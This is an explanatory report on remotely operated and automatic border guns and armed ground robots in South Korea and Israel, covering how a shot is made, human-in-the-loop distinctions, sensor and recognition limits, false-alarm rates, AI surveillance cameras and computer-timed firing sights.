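# Armed sentry guns and ground robots at borders: from remote control to automatic fire

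## Border guns and armed robots: what they are and how a shot is made

Several states guard stretches of their borders with remotely operated guns. The gun sits on a tower, a bunker or a vehicle with cameras beside the barrel, and a soldier in a control room watches the video and fires. South Korea and Israel are the best-known users. South Korea faces the North across the demilitarised zone (DMZ), a strip about 4 km wide, and Israel has lined the boundary of the Gaza Strip with remote guns. Software in some of these weapons can already find a person and keep the barrel pointed at them as they move, so the soldier only has to give permission to shoot.

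That permission is the only difference between a remote-controlled gun of this kind and an automatic one. A gun that detects, tracks and aims by itself needs no new sensor or motor to fire by itself, only a change at the point where the software waits for a human command. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a South Korean turret, the Super aEgis II, that has both kinds of mode. The same turret can wait for an operator's password and firing command, fire while an operator watches, or fire with nobody watching.

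### The machines and their buyers

A sentry gun is a gun on a fixed post or tower, with its own sensors, that a soldier can aim and fire remotely. Boulanin and Verbruggen use a narrower term, robotic sentry weapon, for a gun turret that can automatically detect and track targets and potentially engage them. Their definition would exclude a gun that a soldier has to aim by joystick throughout.

A remote weapon station is a motorised gun mount with cameras, which an operator aims and fires while watching a screen. The US Army's standard model, CROWS, combines a stabilised mount with a daytime video camera, a thermal camera, a laser rangefinder and fire-control software. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Killer Robots* lists four weapons that fit it, from a light machine gun to a grenade launcher. The operator normally sits inside the vehicle that carries the mount. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel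 Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* presents the border gun as a way to move the operator farther from the weapon. Soldiers on the southern US border have also used CROWS purely as a long-range camera, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD systems bolster border security operations*.

An armed ground vehicle has no crew aboard and carries a weapon, often a remote weapon station on its roof. Asia Business Daily reported in 2020 that South Korea's HR-Sherpa carries one built by the arms maker Hyundai Wia. Much smaller machines can also carry weapons. Janes reported that Teledyne FLIR showed a backpack-sized robot armed with a twin 40 mm grenade launcher and equipped with an automated targeting aid at the DSEI arms fair in September 2025.

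Designers of a stationary gun can ignore the power, communications and traction problems of a mobile one, as The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) pointed out. The standard Super aEgis II runs on 220-volt mains and receives its commands over a wired network, according to the specification reproduced in Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, whereas a vehicle on patrol has neither connection.

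Border forces want these machines partly because borders are long. The DMZ runs for about 250 km. DoDAAM, which makes the Super aEgis II, says it can spot a human-sized target at night from 2.2 km away, so in theory fewer than sixty turrets, each watching 2.2 km to either side, could cover the entire line. Hills and trees would block some of their view, so the real number would be higher, but the turrets would still appeal to an army that otherwise has to post soldiers along the whole line.

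Guards also get tired. Huh Kwang-hak, a spokesman for Samsung Techwin, which makes and sells sentry guns, told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that human soldiers "can easily fall asleep", a remark that Blake Stilwell of the website We Are The Mighty later quoted. *DMZ, 무인매복경계로 작전 개념을 전환할 때다*, a 2026 opinion piece in Kyunghyang Shinmun, raises the same worry about guards who watch monitors for hours. It also notes that fog, rain and snow degrade optical equipment, and this applies equally to the cameras on an unmanned gun.

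Danger to soldiers is another reason to use robots. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine injured three South Koreans in the DMZ, and South Korea's army chief of staff, Kim Kyu-ha, told the US commander in Korea that robots and drones should go in instead of soldiers. The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026) reports that both men wanted thorough testing first, and that Kim worried about a machine straying across the line between the two Koreas. South Korea is also running short of recruits. It wants to cut its border guard from about 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, according to UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*.

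Most of these are reasons to keep soldiers at a distance, not to let guns fire automatically. Kim asked for machines to take over dangerous missions but did not propose that they shoot. Shin (2026), in *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall*, reported that the defence ministry's interest in Hyundai's robots is for noncombat work such as surveillance and logistics. A remotely fired gun already keeps its operator away from the mines and the cold. The shortage of recruits is harder to solve with remote control, because the guns still need crews. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that the SGR-A1, Samsung's sentry gun, needs at least two people per robot, an operator and a commander. Running one gun around the clock in three shifts therefore takes at least six people. Remote control saves a substantial number of soldiers only when one crew looks after many guns, but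 the more guns a crew has, the less attention it can give to each alarm.

### From a figure in the dark to a shot

The engagement sequence is the series of steps that ends in a shot: detecting a target, classifying it, tracking it, aiming, authorising fire and firing.

Detection begins when a thermal camera registers a warm patch moving against colder ground. OhmyNews' *DMZ 돌아다니는 '살인병기'... 미 언론 질문에 침묵한 한국*, a critical column about the SGR-A1, describes this happening at 500 metres in total darkness. The software then compares the patch's heat and movement with stored patterns and labels it a person or an animal, which takes a few seconds in the OhmyNews account. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, robotic sentry weapons can recognise a human being but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

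Tracking means following the same figure from one frame to the next, including when it passes behind a bush and reappears. To aim the gun, motors turn it toward the target, the laser measures the distance, and the software can correct for the bullet's drop. These steps take little time. The Super aEgis II turns at 60 degrees a second, so it can turn to face a target directly behind it in three seconds.

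At this point, either a person authorises the shot or the gun fires without authorisation. In the usual arrangement, an alarm goes off in a command centre and an operator uses the gun's cameras and microphones to try to identify the intruder, as Popular Science (2010) described for the SGR-A1. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that the operator can call out a warning through the gun's audio equipment and wait for a reaction. If the operator then decides to fire, an electrical signal works the trigger.

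The time an operator has depends on how far away the figure is and how fast it moves. At 5 km/h, the figure takes six minutes to cover 500 metres. A runner might take two. From 2.2 km away the walk takes nearly half an hour, but the operator has all of that time only if the camera keeps a clear view.

Those time margins are long compared with those of the automatic weapons that armies already accept. An active protection system, which shoots down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank, has to act faster than any human could. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention one that reacts in less than a thousandth of a second. They found that most weapons able to engage by themselves are defences of this sort, which armies mean to fire automatically only when a person would be too slow. Somebody walking towards a fence leaves a person time to decide. An armed group rushing the fence, or a gunman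 already shooting, leaves less time, but still seconds. Speed is therefore the best argument for automatic fire against missiles, but a much weaker one for a gun that guards a border against people on foot.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the human role in the sequence. Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation, published them in a 2012 classification that Boulanin and Verbruggen adopted.

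With a human in the loop, the machine may do everything up to and including aiming, but it cannot fire until a person approves the particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire without approval while a person watches, and that person can intervene only by stopping it before the shot or cutting the burst short. With a human out of the loop, the weapon can fire with nobody supervising it at that moment. People made their decisions earlier, when they chose the site, set the zone the gun covers and switched it on.

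The three arrangements differ in what happens if the operator falls asleep. With a human in the loop, the gun does not fire and the figure reaches the fence. With a human on the loop, the gun fires because nobody stops it, and with a human out of the loop, it fires without needing an operator at all. A human on the loop therefore protects the person at the fence only if they are alert, have a working connection and have enough time between the alarm and the shot to intervene.

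The term "in the loop" also covers a wide range of human roles. One soldier may spot a figure on a screen, watch it for five minutes and aim the gun by hand. Another may look up to find a box already drawn around a grey shape, the gun aimed at it and a key to press. Both are in the loop and can refuse to fire, but the second is mostly judging the machine's suggestion and knows little about the figure that the software did not supply.

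Legal and political definitions of autonomous weapons tend to depend on whether a person must authorise the shot. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A sentry gun meets that definition if it fires without waiting for a person to approve each target, but not if it waits for approval, however much of the earlier work its software does.

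Among 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting, Boulanin and Verbruggen of SIPRI counted 50 that only assist a human who decides whether to attack, and 49 that can attack without an operator's direct involvement. They could not establish whether another 31 could engage by themselves. Almost all of the remaining 24 were unarmed. Border guns make up a very small part of these totals, which also include air defences, missiles and many other systems.

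### The main systems

The table covers the guns and vehicles mentioned most often in the debate about armed borders. The SMASH Hopper is a light Israeli mount whose computer helps to time the shot, and the remote K-6 gun is South Korea's heavy machine gun on a remotely controlled mount. A dagger (†) marks points on which accounts conflict. A double dagger (‡) marks a statement whose only source is the weapon's maker or the army that uses it.

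| System | Maker | Year | Place | Weapon | Who fires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 (also SGR-1) | Samsung Techwin, South Korea | 2006 | Trial at a South Korean guard post, 2010†; experimental use in Iraq and Afghanistan | Light machine gun or 40 mm grenade launcher | Remote operator; automatic mode† | Retired by 2017 |
| Super aEgis II | DoDAAM, South Korea | 2010 | Qatar and United Arab Emirates; DMZ† | 12.7 mm machine gun; 40 mm grenade launcher as an option | Operator, after entering a password‡; automatic modes available | In use in 2017 |
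| Sentry Tech | Rafael, Israel | 2007 | Gaza boundary | Machine gun, 7.62 mm or 12.7 mm† | Remote operator | In use in 2017; Hamas attacked the towers in October 2023 |
| Remote K-6 gun | Maker of the border mount not established | In use by 2020 | South Korean border posts | 12.7 mm machine gun | Remote operator | In use; army ordered checks on K6 guns in 2026 |
| SMASH Hopper | Smart Shooter, Israel | About 2020 | Hebron, West Bank | Rifle or light machine gun | Remote operator, with a computer timing the shot‡ | On sale |
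| Guardium (vehicle) | G-NIUS, Israel | About 2008 | Gaza boundary | Patrolled mostly unarmed; could carry a remote gun† | Remote operator | Replaced by newer vehicles |
| Jaguar (vehicle) | Israel Aerospace Industries | 2021 | Gaza boundary | 7.62 mm machine gun | Remote operator‡ | In service from 2021 |

Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives Sentry Tech's calibre as 7.62 mm, while other sources give 12.7 mm. The towers may have carried both.

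Sources disagree more seriously about where the Korean guns were placed. Boulanin and Verbruggen state that neither the SGR-A1 nor the Super aEgis II was ever in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. Army Technology, drawing on the Yonhap news agency, placed the SGR-1 trial at a guard post on the southern side of the buffer zone, and StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing Super aEgis II turrets along the DMZ.

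A position just outside the southern edge would fit nearly all of these accounts. The argument from the armistice is weak. The army keeps guard posts inside the zone, as the Kyunghyang Shinmun piece mentions, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Empty guns on the front line* describes K6 heavy machine guns as routine at front-line guard posts. If the armistice did not keep those out, it cannot by itself prove that a sentry gun was never there. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026) does repeat the claim about gun towers along the DMZ, but in almost the same words as fifteen years earlier, so it is hardly fresh confirmation.

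The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial also reports that the army's 1st Corps, which holds the western front, had its posts keep K-6 guns unloaded from the first half of 2026, with the ammunition stored separately. The editorial does not specifically mention remote mounts. If the order covered them, a soldier would have had to go to the gun and load it before anyone could fire it remotely.

The Super aEgis II can be fired by an operator or fire automatically, depending on how the customer has it set up. Boulanin and Verbruggen report DoDAAM's statement that every user had chosen to keep a human in the loop. StrategyPage (2020) found it unclear whether the gun had ever fired on people in automatic mode, and reported that customers can have most of the safety features changed.

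### How many models there are

Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of robotic sentry weapon in the world in 2017: the SGR-A1, the Super aEgis II and Sentry Tech. They list all three under autonomous engagement in their appendix, but write in the main text that the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech can reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes over. If the main text is right, only the Super aEgis II could fire by itself.

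No newer survey has replaced that count. Kayser (2022) selected ten examples of weapons with growing autonomy for *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a report for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, but did not attempt a census. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) reported no known comprehensive, up-to-date review across land, air and sea.

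Other candidates for the list are easy to find, mostly in sales material. *Intelligent Remote Weapon System*, from the American firm OKSI, advertises a gun called the Sentry that scans for, detects, classifies, tracks and reports threats by itself, but does not include firing among those functions. NextGen Defense reported in February 2025 that the Indian Army had introduced a weapon able to track, target and eliminate a threat within 10 milliseconds. If that figure covers the whole sequence and not just the computing, no human could approve the shot in that time.

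Ordinary gun mounts that look much like robotic sentry weapons would also complicate a new count, which was rarely a problem in 2017. Hyundai Wia, for example, now offers a remote weapon station with a 7.62 mm machine gun and real-time object recognition. Software and settings determine whether such a mount waits for an operator, so a photograph of the gun on its tower would not show whether it does.

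## What the sensors can and cannot tell about a person

An operator in a control room and a gun in automatic mode depend entirely on the same sensors, mounted on the tower and along the fence. These sensors are good at detecting warm, moving objects but much worse at identifying them, and distance and bad weather make identification harder.

### What each sensor measures

A day camera records reflected visible light. Its picture has colour and texture, so at close range it can show a uniform, a rifle or a basket. After dark it needs another source of light, and the Super aEgis II has a laser illuminator that works like a searchlight. Army Guide gives two figures for the zoom on the turret's colour camera, 30x and 35x, in the same listing.

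A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off as infrared radiation. It needs no light, but it depends on differences in temperature. These can vanish on a hot afternoon, when rocks and soil may be as warm as the clothes of someone walking past. The picture also has no true colour, so a farmer's coat and a camouflage jacket at the same temperature can look alike.

Both kinds of camera work less well in fog, rain and snow, because water in the air scatters and absorbs radiation before it reaches the lens. Companies that sell border guns tend to play this down. Samsung Techwin promises in its sales brochure, *Samsung SGR Series*, to detect people and vehicles regardless of weather, but it also offers a separate ground radar for harsh weather. DoDAAM's turret comes with image enhancement for fog, snow and rain, which can sharpen a faint shape but cannot restore detail that never reached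 the lens.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Efficacy analysis for the AI-based Scientific Border Security System based on Radar* that South Korea's existing camera system at front-line outposts detects and identifies fairly well in good weather but falls somewhat short in rain and fog. They tested whether radar could help, using equipment that one army division had acquired under a 2021 pilot project.

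Radar sends out radio waves and uses the reflections to measure an object's distance, direction and speed, and how strongly it reflects. Radio waves get through fog and rain much better than light does, but they give a far less detailed picture, in which a person may be only a dot. Asia Business Daily's *24-Hour Ironclad Surveillance Integrated with AI* describes a coastal radar site where soldiers used to judge whether each dot was a real object. Software there now sorts the dots with six algorithms that analyse reflecting area, speed and repeated patterns, among other things. It alerts the soldiers if an object shows any of 16 kinds of abnormal behaviour, such as a sudden burst of speed. A smuggler's boat would probably trigger an alert, but so might a fishing boat hurrying to harbour before a storm.

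A laser rangefinder measures distance by firing a pulse of light and timing its reflection. From a target 2 km away, the pulse returns in about 13 millionths of a second. Gunners need the distance for aiming, but it also helps with classification, because distance and size on the screen together give an object's real size. A hare sitting upright 600 metres away looks about as big on the screen as a person standing at 2 km, but the rangefinder can show that the hare is much closer. The reading can be wrong if the pulse bounces off a branch or a bank of fog in front of the target.

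Fence sensors do not need a line of sight. South Korea has run fibre-optic cable along its barbed wire, and a disturbance to the fence changes the light passing through the cable. In 2021 the country also planned to try sound sensors that analyse noises near the fence and point a linked camera at their source, according to Aju News' *S. Korea's military to test two new surveillance systems in border areas*. Darkness and fog make little difference to these devices, but wind and animals can also shake a fence. Their main drawback is that they react late. A defence built around the fence discovers infiltrators only once they have reached it, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun opinion piece.

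Terrain limits everything except the fence sensors. Ridges block cameras and lasers, and a gully can hide someone walking upright. Dense leaves also block cameras and weaken ordinary radar. Korea Pro's *Artificial intelligence takes center stage in South Korea's defense strategy* (2024) reported that the army's 5th Division, on the central front, had therefore tried foliage-penetrating radar. This type of radar uses longer waves, which pass through leaves more easily but again give somewhat less detail.

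### How many pixels it takes to recognise a person

Advertised ranges are usually for detection, which only means noticing that something is there. Recognition means telling what kind of thing it is, such as a person rather than a deer. Identification is a finer distinction, which for a border guard might mean telling a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a hoe.

In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army night-vision laboratory, worked out how much detail an observer needs to detect, recognise or identify a target. Engineers still use his results, known as the Johnson criteria. Converted to digital images, the criteria are about 2 pixels across the target for a 50% chance of detection, 8 for recognition and 13 for identification.

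A hypothetical camera with a picture 640 pixels wide and a 2-degree field of view would cover a strip 2 × 2,000 × tan(1°) ≈ 70 metres wide at 2 km, or about 9.2 pixels per metre. A person 0.5 metres wide would span about 4.6 pixels, which is enough to detect them but too few to recognise them.

The same camera reaches the 2-pixel threshold at about 4.6 km, the 8-pixel threshold at 1.1 km and the 13-pixel threshold at 700 metres. A seller could truthfully quote any of the three as its range. All three distances assume clear air and a 50% chance of success. On the curve that engineers commonly use with the criteria, doubling the number of pixels raises that chance to roughly 95%, so recognition with this camera would be reliable only at less than 600 metres.

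A stronger zoom would put more pixels on the person but narrow the view. With a 2-degree view, the camera needs 45 positions to search a quarter-circle. If it spends two seconds on each, it returns to the first after a minute and a half, and by then someone walking at 5 km/h has moved 125 metres. To get around this, Samsung gave its gun two independent sets of cameras, so that one can follow a target while the other keeps searching. The thermal camera on the Super aEgis II instead has two fields of view, presumably a wide one for searching and a narrow one for a closer look.

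Johnson tested human observers, and software may do better or worse than they did. A program can combine many frames and use a figure's movement, which a still picture does not show. But if a rifle is thinner than one pixel, the frames contain very little information about it.

### Why one gun has a range of both 500 metres and 4 km

The published ranges cover different tasks, and almost all of them come from makers or buyers.

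| Machine | By day | At night | What the figure covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II | 3 km | 2.2 km | Detecting a human-sized target | DoDAAM, the maker |
| SGR-A1 | 500 m | Not given | Detecting movement with a colour camera | Korean sources cited by Tom's Hardware |
| SGR-A1 | 4 km | 2 km | Reach of the sensors | General reference listings |
| STAR-1, a Samsung patrol vehicle | 4 km | 2 km | Detecting targets | Samsung Techwin's publicity |
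| Rail-mounted camera robot | Over 1 km | Over 200 m | Detecting unusual movement by objects 0.3 m across | South Korea's arms-buying agency |

Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* gives the lower figure for the SGR-A1. The higher one may belong to another machine, Samsung's STAR-1 vehicle. Security Informed, a trade website, reported from a security fair that the STAR-1 could detect targets at 4 km and track them by laser at 2 km, and at half those distances at night. The detection ranges exactly match those in circulation for the gun. Either the two machines shared sensors, or someone copied the vehicle's figures into a description of the gun.

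The gap between the 4 km and 500 metre figures may also have a more innocent explanation. Samsung sold the related SGR-2, a camera unit, with a choice of cameras that had different ranges, and the gun may also have changed between versions. Even if the camera stayed the same, different definitions of range could account for most of the gap. By the Johnson criteria, a camera's detection range is six and a half times its identification range, and 4 km is eight times 500 metres. However, Tom's Hardware described the 500 metres as the distance for detecting movement, which counts against this explanation.

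Boulanin and Verbruggen took their figures for the Super aEgis II from DoDAAM, so the fact that Army Guide lists the same ones does not independently confirm them. Neither source gives a range for recognition or identification. If DoDAAM used the 2-pixel standard, the turret's thermal camera would have an even chance of recognising a person at about 550 metres at night and of identifying one at about 340 metres. An army that placed its turrets by that recognition range would need about 230 of them to cover the DMZ, compared with fewer than sixty if it placed them by detection range.

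The rail robot that Janes described in 2021 moves at 5 metres a second. Its sensor range falls by about four-fifths at night if the quoted minimums are close to its real limits, while the Super aEgis II turret loses only about a quarter. The robot had to detect smaller objects, and it may have used an ordinary camera, whereas the turret has a thermal one.

### Why most alarms can be false even when the software is good

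Intruders are rare, and wind, animals and patrols are not. This has a large effect on what an alarm is worth.

In a hypothetical example, the cameras on a stretch of border register 10,000 moving objects, of which 10 are intruders. The software catches 99% of the intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average, it raises 9.9 correct alarms (99% of 10) and 99.9 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only about 9% of the alarms are real.

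With a single intruder among the 10,000 objects, the share of real alarms drops to about 1%. To make half the alarms real in the original example, the software would have to flag only about 0.1% of harmless objects, a tenfold improvement. An engineer can usually lower that rate by making the software more cautious about raising alarms, but it will then miss more people who crawl or hide under a blanket.

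A soldier who has checked ten alarms and found only deer may not look carefully at the eleventh. This is a weakness of having a person check alarms before the gun fires, but automatic fire would be worse. In this example, a gun that fired at every alarm would fire at about ten harmless targets for each intruder, and some of those targets could be South Korean soldiers on patrol.

South Korean officials have cited a study that put the false alarm rate of AI surveillance at 1%. Korea Pro, which reported the figure in 2024, did not name the study or explain what the percentage referred to. It could mean that 1% of harmless objects set off an alarm, as in the example above. It could also mean that 1% of alarms are false, which would be much harder to achieve. With the same 10 intruders, the software could flag only about one harmless object in 100,000.

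### South Korea's AI cameras

In October 2012 a North Korean soldier walked across the DMZ without being stopped and knocked on the window of a South Korean barracks to defect. According to Asia Business Daily's *The Foundation of National Security Lies in Soldiers*, the army responded with a surveillance system of radar, cameras, thermal devices and fence sensors for its general outposts, which are along the southern edge of the zone.

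The system worked badly. Yang reported in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that the companies competing to supply it failed the required tests and that the military then relaxed its requirements. The system had 2,749 malfunctions and errors between September 2015 and August 2020, about 1.5 a day. This total appears to combine broken equipment with other faults, so it is not a false alarm rate.

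In *휴전선 경계 AI가 책임진다…동부전선 GOP 과학화 경계시스템 연말까지 구축*, a January 2024 newspaper report by Kang, a military official said the old cameras raised so many false alarms because they reacted to changes in pixels. A tree moving in the wind could set them off. Soldiers got so tired of the alarms that they had to swap places every 20 minutes. They also had to keep going out to check, and the system reduced the number of soldiers needed by less than the army had hoped.

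The new software has to identify what is moving. The 5th Division began switching to it in 2022, and its thermal devices are supposed to distinguish human from animal movement. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), South Korea's arms-buying agency, then ordered cameras with AI image analysis from S-1, a security company affiliated with Samsung. Workers finished installing them at the 22nd Division, on the east coast, in December 2024. DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) dates the switch-on to 3 January 2025.

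Such software learns from example pictures, so its performance depends heavily on what those pictures show. The 5th Division's sector has both mountains and flat ground, which makes it a good place to collect pictures. Choi Gi-il, a defence specialist at Sangji University, told Korea Pro that the army would have to keep retraining the software on newer data. Neither DAPA nor the army appears to have published how many pictures the software learned from, or how many show people crawling, wearing camouflage or walking through snow. Real infiltrators are rare, so South Korean soldiers probably played most of the intruders in the training pictures.

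Infrared training images are especially scarce. In *Deep Learning-based Detection of Military Equipment with Synthetic Infrared Images*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) called this scarcity a major limitation and worked with artificial images. They were trying to detect military equipment, not people. Thermal images of people are easier to find, but most probably show pedestrians at close range rather than a figure in the undergrowth a kilometre away.

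According to Lee's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*, DAPA says the new software can tell people from wildlife and that its infrared cameras work regardless of weather. Spider's Web's *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny*, a Polish article from June 2026, warns that such systems can mistake animals for people and perform worse in rain and fog. Neither source gives measurements. The warning is plausible because a crawling person and a wild boar are both low, warm and slow, and at long range each is only a few pixels wide.

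Little public information exists on how many operators the cameras need per kilometre. Military authorities expect a company of about 100 soldiers to do the work of a battalion of about 500, but this is a projection and covers more than watching screens. Asia Business Daily's *Army 23rd Security Brigade Maintains 24-Hour Vigilance with Advanced Equipment* describes an outpost that guards 10 km of coast with thermal devices and about ten closed-circuit cameras. That is about one closed-circuit camera per kilometre, but the ratio does not show how many cameras one soldier watches.

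Measured error rates from the outposts would resolve much of the uncertainty about the sensors, but none from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public. DAPA said in January 2025 that the new cameras were working efficiently by day, at night and in poor weather, and had helped reduce the problems caused by false alarms. It gave no numbers, and it had earlier declined a request from Janes for more information. In August 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, received a briefing on the results of the 5th Division's trial. Oh's *안규백 국방장관, 육군 5사단 GP·GOP 점검* reported the visit but not the results.

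In January 2024 the defence ministry planned to have AI surveillance at all general outposts and coastal units by 2026, but the army now expects to finish upgrading the outpost system in 2028 and the coastal one in 2031 (Oh, 2026, *육군, 군단별 'GOP 경비여단' 만든다… 경계병력 2만2000명→6000명*). The ministry is counting on the software to replace most of the border guard, yet outsiders still cannot check whether it is good enough. The delay does not prove that it performs badly.

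### Raised arms, hidden explosives and uniforms

Some descriptions credit sentry guns with much more than telling people from animals. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat a claim from a web page that Samsung's SGR-A1 can recognise arms held high in surrender, and another from a 2015 BBC article by Simon Parkin that the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. They also cite Parkin's report that DoDAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform features. They mention no test of any of these three abilities. Samsung's brochure does not list surrender recognition among the SGR-A1's features, and Army Guide's listing for the Super aEgis II mentions neither explosives nor uniforms.

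Recognising raised arms is the most believable claim. Software can now locate a person's limbs in ordinary video at close range, but at a distance there may be too little to see. In the imaginary camera above, an arm 10 cm thick spans 2 pixels at about 900 metres and less than one at 2 km. People also surrender by dropping a weapon, lying down or waving a cloth, and a wounded person may be unable to lift their arms. A gun that spared only people with raised arms would spare none of these people, although the law protects anyone who clearly surrenders.

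The claim about explosives is much harder to believe. Army Guide lists a colour camera, a thermal camera and a laser for the turret, and none of them can see through a coat. A thermal camera might show a cool patch where a bulky object keeps body heat from reaching the cloth, but only at close range, and a water bottle or a thick book could produce the same patch. DoDAAM also offers other sensor packages, so nobody can assess the claim without knowing which sensor it refers to and at what distance.

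Uniform recognition was still a plan in the 2015 report. It would need a good view in daylight, because a thermal camera does not show the colours of a camouflage pattern. A uniform can also be misleading, because an infiltrator can wear a South Korean one and a North Korean defector will often be a soldier wearing his own uniform.

### Why heat and motion do not reveal a civilian

Whether someone is a civilian depends on facts that a thermal camera cannot detect, such as whether they belong to an army or are taking part in an attack. A soldier and a farmer of the same build, walking at the same speed, look nearly the same in a thermal image. A visible rifle would help to tell them apart, but guards, hunters and defectors can all carry one.

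Behaviour is not much easier to interpret. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that no system in service in October 2017 could pick out suspicious human behaviour on a battlefield. The best software of the time could recognise walking, running or waving, but not why a person was running. Software can now describe a scene in some detail, but it still relies on the picture alone, which may not show whether someone running towards a fence at night is attacking or escaping.

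Sentry guns have got around this by relying on where a person is. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the SGR-A1 treats anyone who enters the DMZ as an enemy, then tries to identify them by voice recognition and an access code. Tom's Hardware reported that the gun would have no speaker for warnings, but Samsung's brochure offers an acoustic device for issuing them. An access code can only show that a person knows it, and neither the soldier who knocked on the barracks window in 2012 nor a lost farmer would have known it.

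## Guns that aim and time the shot by computer, and the demand created by drones

Poor images make it hard for an operator to decide whom to shoot at. The rest is mostly measurement and arithmetic, which a computer does better than most soldiers. Fire-control software tracks the chosen target, calculates where it will be when the bullet arrives, and either turns the gun or shows the shooter where to aim. In some weapons, it also times the shot.

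### From locking on to firing

Moving targets are hard to hit without a computer's help. A bullet that averages 700 m/s takes a little under 0.6 seconds to travel 400 metres. In that time, a person running across the line of fire at 5 m/s covers nearly 3 metres, and a drone flying at 30 m/s covers 17. The shooter has to aim at where the target will be when the bullet arrives, and will miss if they slightly misjudge its distance or speed.

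The Israeli company Smart Shooter sells a rifle sight called SMASH that makes these corrections. Wasserbly (2023) described the steps. The software draws a box around a possible target, and the soldier presses a switch to lock on to it. When the soldier pulls the trigger, the rifle fires only once its aim, adjusted for movement, should produce a hit. Like the maker, a British soldier who demonstrated the sight to Janes said that it releases the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible.

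Smart Shooter advertises one hit for every shot, but an RAF officer quoted by Forces News put a trained user's chance of hitting with the first round at up to 80%.

The idea is older than SMASH. The American TrackingPoint rifle borrowed it from combat aircraft. According to Modern Firearms' *Tracking Point*, the shooter gives the rifle only a general permission to fire, and a computer calculates when to fire.

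The rifleman gives permission to fire at a target, but the computer times the shot. The delay is probably a fraction of a second in most cases, but it could be longer if the target keeps ducking behind a wall. Meanwhile the person may raise their hands, or a child may step out beside them. The software checks whether the bullet will hit the selected target, not whether anyone should still be shooting at it. The rifleman can presumably cancel by letting go of the trigger, but needs time to notice the change and react.

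Smart Shooter promotes the sight for use against a gunman hiding behind a hostage, when timing matters most. The shooter selects the gunman and pulls the trigger, and the computer makes what Smart Shooter calls "the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". A steadier, better-timed shot could well save the hostage. But the decision to shoot includes judging whether the hostage is safe at that instant, and the shooter has left that judgment to a program that calculates whether the shot will hit.

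Computer-timed firing still counts as having a human in the loop, because the computer can delay or block a shot but cannot start one. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the loop concept suited simpler, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness as systems have become more complex. For SMASH, the concept is still useful for showing that the rifle needs permission to fire, though it doesn't indicate how long that permission lasts.

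### The SMASH Hopper and the West Bank turrets

In July 2020 Smart Shooter unveiled the SMASH Hopper, a motorised mount that lets a soldier fire an assault rifle remotely. It weighed 15 kg and could be fitted to a tripod, a mast, a light vehicle or a medium-sized unmanned vehicle, according to Lappin, in *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*. Company sources said that hardware and software safety features ensured that only its operator could fire it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter develops SMASH Hopper to be mounted on armored vehicles*, Shir Ahuvia, a Smart Shooter executive, called it the "same system" as the company's rifle sight, and the chief executive, Michal Mor, recommended it for borders.

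Smart Shooter's sales brochure, *SMASH HOPPER* (2024), lists automatic scanning and target detection, and an engagement cycle with automatic and manual modes, but does not define the modes. "Automatic" could mean that the computer times a shot the operator has ordered, as in the rifle sight, or that the gun carries out the whole sequence by itself. Mor's public statements support the first meaning.

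The best outside account of Smart Shooter's turrets in use is an Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). The Israeli army had put two turrets on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp and recently installed others in Hebron. The turrets fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. Soldiers inside a guard tower chose targets and fired at the touch of a button. Mor said there was always "a man in the loop" who decided whether a target was legitimate, and that soldiers could lock the turret onto a particular person in a crowd or a part of the body.

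The AP photographed the turrets at Al-Aroub. Residents described the gas and said the guns fired without warning, and a student, Kamel abu Hishesh, said they were "even faster than the soldiers". That would fit a gun that aims by computer and waits for a command, but a resident on the street could not see whether anyone gave one. The evidence that a person selects every target comes from the company and the army. Their account is plausible, and nobody in the report contradicts it, but the AP does not say its reporters watched an operator at work.

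The army also said that precise aim let soldiers hit less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders. A spokeswoman for the Israeli rights group B'Tselem pointed out that sponge-tipped bullets can kill, so precision could matter a great deal for them, but it matters much less for tear gas. Residents told the AP that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the hillside in tear gas, and a shopkeeper described keeping doors and windows shut.

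In 2022 the army said that it was testing the turrets and using only nonlethal ammunition. The Hopper brochure lists only rifles, and sponge rounds and gas canisters normally need a launcher, so the turrets probably carried a nonstandard weapon. Smart Shooter advertises that weapons can be installed quickly, so whether the turrets remain nonlethal depends on what soldiers fit and load, not on the mount.

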